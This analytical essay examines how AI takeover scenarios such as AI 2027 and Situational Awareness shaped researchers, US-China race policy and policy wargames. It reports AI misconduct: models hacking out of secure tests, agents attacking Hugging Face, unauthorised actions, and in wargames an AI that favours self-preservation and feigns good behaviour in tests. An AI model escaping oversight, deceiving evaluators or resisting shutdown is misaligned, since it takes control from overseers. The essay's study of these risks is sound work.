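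Coxon had known the argument for about a decade, and he acted on it after incidents and his own experience of the models made it urgent. Kokotajlo, a scenario writer who had been his colleague at OpenAI, influenced him more personally. On a walk through the Berkeley campus, he encouraged Coxon to resign, and he then helped to spread Coxon's post. This is better evidence of Kokotajlo's influence than of AI 2027's. The scenario made Kokotajlo well known, but he could have had the same conversation with Coxon if it had never been published.

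Coxon said the earlier departures had felt like "the warm-up to actual crunchtime". "Crunchtime 2027" was the runner-up title for the scenario by Kokotajlo's team, but people who work on AI safety had used the word for years, so Coxon may not have taken it from the scenario. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he used an older fictional comparison, saying that AI's development doesn't look that different from *Terminator*.

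### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, reached about 6 million with a very similar message in 2024. Paddo thinks the difference was that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Lichtenberg points to growing hostility to data centres and to cascades in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

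Both explanations could be right. The 80,000 Hours film, with its 10 million views, may also have made some people readier to listen, but the post reached so many more people that it clearly didn't depend on that audience. Coxon had also evidently arranged some coverage in advance, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before he posted.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger had held similar views for a long time, so AI 2027 can't have introduced him to them. He worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and in 2019 he co-wrote a paper on how training could give an AI goals that its developers did not intend.

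Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that can nudge it towards better behaviour, and he cited as evidence the models that had recently hacked their way out of secure tests, Nolan reports. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to his account in Common Dreams, his colleagues keep building AI partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

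Marks's reasons therefore come mainly from direct experience with the models and the people who build them. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as a researcher at Anthropic, but according to the summary of the *Journal* profile, he had quit in August with a warning of his own.

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano explained why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that recent progress and the continued difficulty of alignment had convinced him that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI years earlier, and his widely read 2019 essay,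 "What failure looks like", described how people could gradually or suddenly lose control to AI. He wrote that essay before AI 2027 was published, so his concern about takeover did not originate with that scenario.

### Dan Selsam's change of mind

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam (2026) gives the fullest account of a change in belief. He had always thought some forms of AI could lead humanity to a bad future or no future at all, but he had expected language models to become an ordinary technology with clear limits, as earlier kinds of AI had. They need far more data than people do to learn the same things, and after training they learn only superficially. He still thinks these are real weaknesses, but he no longer thinks they limit the danger much.

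Selsam's central argument starts from the empirical premise that training gives models goals nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve them. Its second premise, a logical one, is that a model able to overpower humanity would have many new ways to achieve its goals, including ways that people would hate. He concludes that nobody should be confident a model would behave as intended once it realised that people could no longer constrain it. The argument is abstract, with no company, date or plot. Selsam says it is impossible to predict exactly what such a model would do, but his best guess is runaway industrialisation that leaves the planet uninhabitable for people.

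Selsam supports the first premise with the example of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They sacrificed themselves for the good of the group, which he thinks nobody would have predicted even with full knowledge of the security mistakes involved. A detailed scenario could easily have got this wrong or left it out as too strange. Because the incident was real, Selsam could cite it without relying on an author's imagination.

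His position leaves too little room for contrary evidence. He expects future models to recognise tests and behave well in them, so good behaviour in tests would not reassure him. He may be right, but then good and bad models would look the same for a long time, and a sceptic could fairly ask what result would change his mind.

Kokotajlo quoted Selsam twice in his opening statement to the Senate. In this case the company researcher influenced the scenario's author, who used a colleague's direct experience to make a point that AI 2027 had made with fictional characters.

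### What the companies did

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that both Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown. But Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

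Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken a more concrete step before that, moving to pause training while they investigated incidents in which models had acted without authorisation. They did so partly in response to the July letter. The incidents and the staff petition are enough to explain this decision. It was also limited, since OpenAI said it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

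Company researchers disagreed about how much a slower pace would help. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Selsam thinks a slower pace alone won't limit the long-term risk enough. He writes that many researchers accept that alignment is unsolved but expect better models to help solve it, and he fears that models may soon give these researchers systematically biased advice.

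AI 2027 bears more directly on the decision whether to keep a company's strongest models for internal use. Most of the AI development in the story happens out of public view. One critic objected that companies would need successful products to keep their investors. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations would keep them investing for the year or so that the intelligence explosion would take. Decisions of this kind are the first place to look for the scenario's influence on a company, because the story is unusually specific about what could go wrong.

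### Old beliefs and private conversations

Many company researchers had thought about AI takeover long before these works were published. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. That is close to Hubinger's estimate four years later, though his covered only the next decade. A scenario published in 2025 would rarely be the source of such a belief, though it could make the belief more vivid or give staff a common example to discuss.

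Most of the discussions that would settle the matter are also private. Coxon wrote that executives speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. Axios's reporters spoke with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. According to the summary of the *Journal* profile, staff argued on Slack and in company meetings about how far AI should be allowed to go before it could improve itself. Someone may well have mentioned Agent-4 in those arguments without outsiders hearing of it.

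Staff may also leave a story out of a public warning even if it influenced them, as Kokotajlo left his own out of his opening statement to the Senate. A researcher who credits direct experience may have paid attention to a model's odd behaviour because a scenario had described something like it. In both cases, public statements would not show whether a scenario had influenced the person.

Messages from April 2025 would be better evidence, especially if staff had written down their forecasts before and after the authors' talk at OpenAI. Such records occasionally become public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed many private emails between its founders, including some about their early worries over who would control AGI.

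## Scenarios read as a reason to race China

Many people at AI companies justify their work by saying that a less responsible developer would otherwise get there first. In Washington, that developer is usually China. A takeover scenario can add to this worry, because a reader who accepts most of it may conclude that America needs to hurry. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AGI is only a few years away.
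2. Progress will then be sudden, because AI will do the research that improves AI.
3. The first country to have it will gain lasting dominance over the rest.
4. The United States must therefore get there before China.

Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American strategy is based on much the same reasoning. The strategy is to speed up AI development at home as much as possible while denying China chips.

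The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three unless the winner can control what it has built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls this the unstated assumption behind the race. If the AI is misaligned, it dominates everyone, including the country that built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing makes this outcome more likely because it leaves less time, money and staff for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work on the problem together.

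A person can believe all of this and still want to race if they think Chinese control would be bad enough. Suppose racing gives the United States a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, but a 30% chance that whoever builds it loses control. A more careful approach changes those figures to 60% and 10%. If American control is worth 1, AI takeover 0 and Chinese control *v*, racing is worth 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) and the careful approach is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*). Racing is therefore better when *v* is below about 0.31. For example, if Chinese control would be as bad as takeover (*v* = 0), racing is better by 0.63 to 0.54. If it would be half as good as American control (*v* = 0.5), the careful approach is better by 0.72 to about 0.67.

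The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the race starts a war, but it shows two reasons someone might favour racing. They might think Chinese control would be almost as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". Someone might also favour racing because they ignore misalignment. Without the 30% and the 10%, racing is better for anyone who even slightly prefers American to Chinese control.

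An official might drop the warning and keep the rest because an armed rival is a more familiar problem than a misaligned AI. Governments have dealt with armed rivals for centuries, and they have export controls, spies and defence contracts to use against them. They have no similar tools for a misaligned AI, and experts disagree about how likely one is. The first three steps also make winning look more valuable. A more convincing scenario can therefore make a reader keener to race, even if it also makes the warning more convincing.

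### *Situational Awareness* and the "Manhattan Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner kept the warning about AI takeover and used it as an argument for racing China. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

*Situational Awareness* makes the full argument in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner starts with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Superintelligence might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to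 three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead could even let a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines.

This third step is open to doubt even if the first two are right. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Others think spies would soon copy whatever the leader had. Aschenbrenner partly agreed with them, since he thought Chinese infiltration of American labs was trivially easy. He proposed locking down the labs, without which the lead he wanted would be worth little.

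His case about China was a forecast. In June 2024 he described Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. But he expected that "if and when" the Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, it would build more data centres than America and steal American algorithms. As evidence that China could build them, he cited its electricity capacity, which had grown in ten years by roughly as much as the United States has in total.

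Aschenbrenner thought that somebody might have to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that the AI could be trusted. A country could do that without losing its lead if it was two years ahead, but not if it was only two months ahead. He dismissed an early treaty as "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He wanted America to wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

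Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not attacking first as it watches America approach total dominance. The plan also requires the American government to care enough about alignment to use its lead to work on it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could give power to a dictator in the United States.

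A US company with a lead over China may also have American competitors close behind it. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese lab and still be afraid to pause for six months because Anthropic might overtake it. Aschenbrenner could reply that his government project would end that competition, but then the plan's safety would depend on the project as well as the lead.

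The series reached people near power. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in 2024, when her father was running for president. If he takes more notice of his family than of official reports, her post could have mattered more than anything a commission wrote. But nothing public seems to show that she discussed the series with him, or which part impressed her.

The closest thing to a policy result came five months after publication, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the top recommendation of the commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up to advise it. The report is almost 800 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, all where it recommends the race. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters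 that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence of that. It also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. To explain it, he cited the Apollo programme, the original Manhattan Project and the likelihood that China would surprise everyone. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner. When the interviewer asked about the danger of losing control, Kuiken said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", though he added that there were risks along the way. His answer is a clear example of how the warning gets set aside, because he was asked whether anyone could control AGI and replied by comparing two governments.

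Kuiken may still have read the essays, or heard about them from someone who had. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions the recommendation and the essays together. It reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years and that the idea reached the mainstream when Aschenbrenner published. If so, he popularised the idea, and a commissioner or an aide might have read him, but this doesn't show that one did.

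Samuel Hammond, the economist who later testified to Congress, had already used the phrase in *Politico* in May 2023, when he called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The order of events is weak evidence that the essays influenced the recommendation, because the commission's members were already looking for ways to compete with China. A draft of the recommendation with a link to the essays, or an email from Kuiken about them, would be good evidence.

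### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 also depicts a race with China, and its critics and defenders disagree about what readers learn from that. The blogger SE Gyges argued in 2025 that people broadly take the story as a warning about competition with China, whatever its authors intended. Gyges thought Alexander's rewriting had made this worse, because the thriller about spies and rival labs is more gripping than the discussion of safety. The story offers a choice between pausing and beating China, and Gyges said that when policymakers are given that choice, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100". In Gyges's view, it would be hard to write a story more likely to turn officials against any regulation of AI.

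Gyges cited Vance as evidence, who said he had read the paper and then answered a question about a pause by worrying about Chinese AI. Gyges also noted that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one is under human control in one of them, so safety and American victory are the same outcome in the story.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had tried to prevent this reading. In a footnote, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add that they "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Kokotajlo has also said that the government in the story is incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three philosophers who later wrote about the triple risk, opposes the race but describes the scenario as predicting one without endorsing it.

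One defender replied to Gyges that China races in both endings, so China can't be what decides humanity's fate. The endings differ because an American committee slows down in only one of them. If China slowed down while America raced, the American AI would be the one to fear.

This is right about the logic of the plot, but Gyges has a point about how the story looks to officials in Washington. In the milder ending, the president uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain the computers of the trailing American companies, so it can slow down and still stay ahead of China. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan of building a lead and using part of it for safety. In the other ending, the lead is only a few months, and people die. An official could reasonably conclude that America needs either an agreement with China or a much bigger lead, and the story offers little basis for choosing between them.

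Another reader defended the effect on Vance as a considerable success, because the vice president didn't immediately reject a pause. This reader argued that American officials had seen almost every new technology as a contest with China for about ten years, and usually thought of AI as an ordinary technology like drones, in which America should lead.

Both sides draw too much from one answer Vance gave Douthat. Vance's fear of China can't show that AI 2027 backfired, since he had argued against cautious regulation at a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out. His openness to a pause doesn't show much either, because Douthat brought up pausing. Vance asked whether China would stop too, which is a reasonable question for anyone who has read AI 2027. A verified agreement would address that concern as well as a race would.

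The AI Futures Project has since argued for coordination more directly. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists preparing to coordinate with adversaries as one of two main priorities for the US government, and its later scenario, *AI 2040*, is built around a slowdown that the US and China agree on. There would have been less need for this if policymakers had generally understood *AI 2027* as an argument for coordination.

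Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, offered a way out of Gyges's dilemma when he testified to the House committee on China in June 2025. He told members that there were two races. One is a familiar competition with China for commercial, military and political advantage, which he wanted America to win by building more and regulating less. The other is a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He said that nobody could win the second race, only survive it, and that doing so might require a narrow treaty with China.

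Beall's distinction lets a politician be tough on China and still worry about takeover, which probably made the worry easier to express to that audience. It is much less clear that a government could act on the distinction. Companies would use the same chips and many of the same researchers in both races, and a model that writes excellent commercial software can also help write its successor. To win the first race without speeding up the second, the government would need a rule about what companies may do with their best models, such as a limit on automated AI research.

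### Older and commercial sources of the race

The idea of an AI race with China was common long before either scenario. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted increasing talk of an AI "arms race". It mentions the Chinese government's July 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030, and Vladimir Putin's remark that September that whoever leads in AI will lead the world.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, follows the idea of an AI race with China from there and finds that companies used it at every stage. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large government contracts.

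The AGI version is nearly as old. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. This was seven years before Aschenbrenner's essays and the commission's report. One official later decided the claim was just a sales pitch.

The first three steps of the inference reached the government together under President Biden. Transformer reports that, after ChatGPT came out, people in policy circles began to combine short timelines, a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage for whoever was first. Biden's officials had announced their main limits on chip exports in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their private talks with Biden's most senior officials always came back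 to China. Aschenbrenner published in the middle of this period, so the officials he was writing for had already heard much of his argument.

The Trump administration then kept the goal of racing China but dropped the premise that AGI would arrive soon. Transformer reports that its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips abroad helps America win, whereas in Aschenbrenner's version it helps China catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, as a sign that the government was not consistently racing to AGI.

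If officials who didn't expect AGI soon still wanted to race, they didn't need a story about AGI in 2027 to reach that conclusion. Opponents of AI regulation also invoked the race with China, and they had never needed a scenario to do so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the race as a central American argument against regulation and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright.

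Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger claim by the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The *Transformer* article is not independent of his work, because it comes from the same research, and its writer and the publication's editor are two of his co-authors. The writer also discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder helped pay for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

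Aschenbrenner's fund, which *Transformer* says managed more than $1.5 billion, stood to gain if governments and companies built more data centres. But he could have started it because he believed his own forecast, and a commercial motive doesn't make the forecast false. Judging whether the race exists requires evidence about China.

### Whether China is racing

China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. *Transformer* says it aims to spread AI to as many industries as possible, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, compares AI to steam engines and electricity, which mattered because they were widely used. This comparison suggests that the commission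 doesn't see AI as a weapon that one country has to get first.

China's allocation of chips and money fits the view that it isn't racing to AGI. A state in such a race would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, and China hasn't. Zhipu AI, one of the country's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but several prominent Chinese scientists think that AGI will need a body and that larger language models won't achieve it.

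People who think the race is real can reasonably reply that a government wouldn't announce a secret programme in a five-year plan, and that China could change course quickly. Kuiken said in May 2025 that Americans should assume China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek had surprised many Americans that January. But this assumption is hard to test, because anyone who holds it can treat a lack of evidence for a Chinese project as a sign that China is hiding it. American officials in the 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but later intelligence showed that it had only four when America had dozens.

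A better reply is that China's progress matters even if China isn't aiming at AGI. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind and copy each advance, American companies will feel the pressure whatever is in China's five-year plan. Anthropic's *2028*, released in May 2026, takes roughly this position and tells two short stories about the year 2028.

In the first story, America has closed the gaps in its export controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China has more reason to cooperate. In the second, America has done nothing, and Chinese labs have kept renting American chips in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American models. They are only a few months behind, and because China puts AI to use faster, its army and hackers gain the most.

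Anthropic avoids some of the usual mistakes by warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and by supporting safety talks with Chinese experts. It also has evidence for its claim that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

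Those tests measure whether a model will help a criminal, and they reveal little about whether it would resist its own developers. No AI escapes human control in either of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, and the outcome depends entirely on which government is ahead. Anthropic clearly hadn't forgotten the risk of losing control, since Jack Clark and Marina Favaro's warning about AI that improves itself came out only weeks later. Like Aschenbrenner, *2028* argues that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing, but a congressional aide who read only *2028* would learn about the race and not about AI takeover.

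The two also disagree about China's prospects. Aschenbrenner thought that China could make good enough chips itself and might outbuild America. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It concludes that China stays close mainly by evading American controls, so Washington could secure the lead by enforcing them. That conclusion suits Anthropic, because enforcement would leave it with fewer competitors and better protect its models. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of religious certainty and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. This seems too harsh, since Anthropic's paper gives figures for chips and safety tests. The criticism is fairer when applied to Anthropic's claims about Chinese intentions, for which it has much less evidence.

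### Readers in China

A group of researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for discussion of AI 2027, concentrating on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after publication. The most prominent article they found appeared within a day and ran on two large sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline omitted everything about China but kept the AI developments. It said that by December 2027 humans would have only a few months left to control their own future.

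Other versions were cut in similar ways. Someone posted 46 minutes of Dwarkesh Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles, ending before the parts on China and misalignment. A blogger who did discuss the race called China "East Big", apparently to avoid attention. Another presented the whole scenario as science fiction and could then mention stolen models and Taiwan. The scenario's website, which includes a story of a coup against the Communist Party, stayed accessible in China.

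The researchers suspect that most of these writers censored themselves. They also suggest that the authorities might have blocked the site if they had regarded a race to AGI as a national priority. The absence of a block is only weak evidence that they did not, because the audience was so small that censors may not have noticed the site. The only full translation the researchers found had 105 views.

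The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread had about 155,000 views. Many people complained that the story was hostile to China. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated the country when so many of the company's employees had come from it. A few thought China should respond by being tougher on the United States. Some suspected that the story was meant to influence American policy. These readers had access to the uncut story and, like Gyges, saw a contest between two countries in it.

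Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep announcing that it already is. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That complaint was about a government document, though, and no Chinese official seems to have cited AI 2027 or *Situational Awareness* as a reason to speed up.

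Chinese leaders had expressed some concern about AI safety well before that conference. In July 2024 the Communist Party released a document on the subject. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered it the clearest sign so far that such worries had reached the top of the party and that the party meant to act on them. When Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima that November, he reportedly asked for more dialogue and described AI as a global challenge like climate change.

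AI 2027 can't have prompted the party's document, which is nine months older. World leaders also tend to sound more cooperative than they are, so neither the document nor the meeting is strong evidence of what China is building. They would not have reassured Aschenbrenner, who argued that a government worried enough about AGI to want a treaty would also have realised how much it could gain by building it first. If he was right, the same worry could lead China to race, but its five-year plan of March 2026 shows little sign that it is racing.

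## Exercises and policy plans built on scenarios

*AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China. Participants in the tabletop exercise based on it decide what each country does. The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a way for the two countries to avoid the race.

### One turn of the exercise

The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because the team considers this the last part of the scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team expects governments to consider extreme moves after that point.

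In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon's game with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. The AI was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put preserving itself above doing what was right for humanity.

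Each turn lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable at the pace of AI 2027. In an invented example of a turn, the president asks whether the AI is safe enough to do research. The head of the company, who wants to stay ahead of China, answers that the tests look good. The safety player asks for a month's delay, but the president is worried about the stolen copy and refuses. The person playing the AI wants it to survive, so they have it behave well and help build its successor. The facilitator then decides the results of these choices and describes the world a few months later.

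The game doesn't seem to have a score. Players pursue their characters' goals, and the group finds out whether the game ends peacefully. This gives the facilitator a lot of power, and one player wished for an accurate simulation instead of a game master's quick judgements. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A game could also overstate an AI's abilities if the facilitator lets it persuade people more easily than a real AI could.

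Most games end with someone building superintelligence, which doesn't always do what people intended. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. The project doesn't seem to have published how many games ended in each way.

The project reports more than 30 runs with 8 to 14 players each, or about 240 to 420 places in total. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but there is no public count of each group. The team also wants to make an online version in which language models play the other characters. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sets an eventual goal of millions of players.

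### RAND's exercises for officials

The think tank RAND runs shorter exercises in which all the players are on the same side. It has held hundreds of AGI simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulation called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts.

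Each run of the RAND exercise took two hours. The players took the roles of National Security Council members, the facilitator played the national security adviser, and nobody played the AI. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hacked vehicles, drones, robots and power systems across the country, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are taking over factories. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing the players recommend in the first can prevent the events of the second.

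The players found that their best response depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a much faster way to trace an attack to its source. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down everything.

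In 2026 RAND Europe ran similar sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three of them, each with 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France. No one has shown that AI 2027 reached an audience nearly this senior in Europe. But these exercises were about criminals misusing a government-backed model, not AI takeover. The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance.

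### Whether playing changes more minds than reading

None of these organisers seems to have published a measure of players' beliefs before and after playing. RAND's note-takers recorded which issues the players discussed and what they said they needed. A paper by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues on another game, Intelligence Rising, draws on 43 sessions over four years, but it reports the facilitators' insights, such as how destabilising AI races are, rather than changes in players' beliefs.

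The remaining evidence is testimonials from the two anonymous players who credited the exercise with a change of career and from Adler, who says in his title that it changed how he thinks about AI risk. But Adler already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the AI 2027 team thanks him for reviewing the scenario. His case shows that a game can affect someone who is already worried. It provides little evidence about sceptics, who are less likely to spend an afternoon playing.

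Playing probably has a larger effect per person than reading does, because players imagine the events for themselves, as Carroll's students did, and can't skim. Someone who has spent two hours playing the president, unable to find out whether an AI is lying, may remember that for longer than a paragraph about it. But even a large effect on each player can be small in total. If the exercise changed the minds of half its players, 30 runs would have changed at most about 210 minds, whereas the website would have changed 1,000 if it persuaded one in a thousand of its first million visitors. The exercise could still matter more if those 210 people included the right congressional staff.

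Kokotajlo's favourite example of a war game, which he described to Lawfare in August 2026, failed to change minds. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played out their plan. The officer playing the Americans hid a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The others dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

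An organiser could test the effect fairly cheaply, because a game has few seats. The organiser could ask people who sign up to write down their estimates of the risk, then toss a coin to decide whether each person plays now or reads the scenario now and plays next month. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the organiser would need about 63 people in each group, or five or six games. In practice the test would need more, because players in the same game influence one another.

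### What the designers decide in advance

A more basic objection is that the players discover only what the designers put in. Players of the AI 2027 exercise cannot find out that AI progress is slow, because the exercise starts with a superhuman coder and the rules make the AI improve on schedule. The designers also choose the odds that a die roll gives the AI bad values. AI takeover will be common if four of the six faces do so and rare if only one does, so the share of games that end in takeover is no guide to how likely takeover is in reality.

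Changing a single role can reverse the result. One person played a version in which the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and the humans won easily by agreeing to a pause. In another version, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily because China had too little computing power to make the US agree to anything. This is interesting as a claim about bargaining, but it also shows how much the outcome depends on the designers' assumptions about the US government.

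The exercises also don't provide independent support for the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of them when they wrote AI 2027, and the current exercise is set in that scenario, so any agreement between the two is partly due to their influence on each other.

The objection does less damage to RAND's exercises, which are only about what officials would need if an attack like this happened. A fire drill can reveal a locked door even if nobody has estimated the chance of a fire. The AI 2027 exercise can be useful in the same way if players treat the starting point as a supposition, but after four vivid hours they may leave thinking it is likely.

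### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed using scenarios to test policies. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things go better, and that many proposals fail this test. For example, someone who wants America to "win the race" to AGI has to say what the country would do in the year before China caught up.

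Legal liability is one of its clearest examples. Suppose that in 2026 Congress makes AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they weren't careless, and that the crisis in AI 2027 then unfolds. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster and isn't sure that it is aligned, while a Chinese company is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control, or shut Agent-4 down and give up its lead. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to change this choice, because after an AI takeover there would be no court to award damages.

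A supporter of liability could answer that the law is for a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and the victims can still sue. The law does work in that scenario. The two sides then disagree about which future is more likely, which is a better argument to have than whether liability is good in general. The supporter could also say that the law was only meant to help a little. The team accepts this, but suggests asking how much one had to distort the scenario before the law made a difference.

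The team also revised its own plan under scrutiny. They wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

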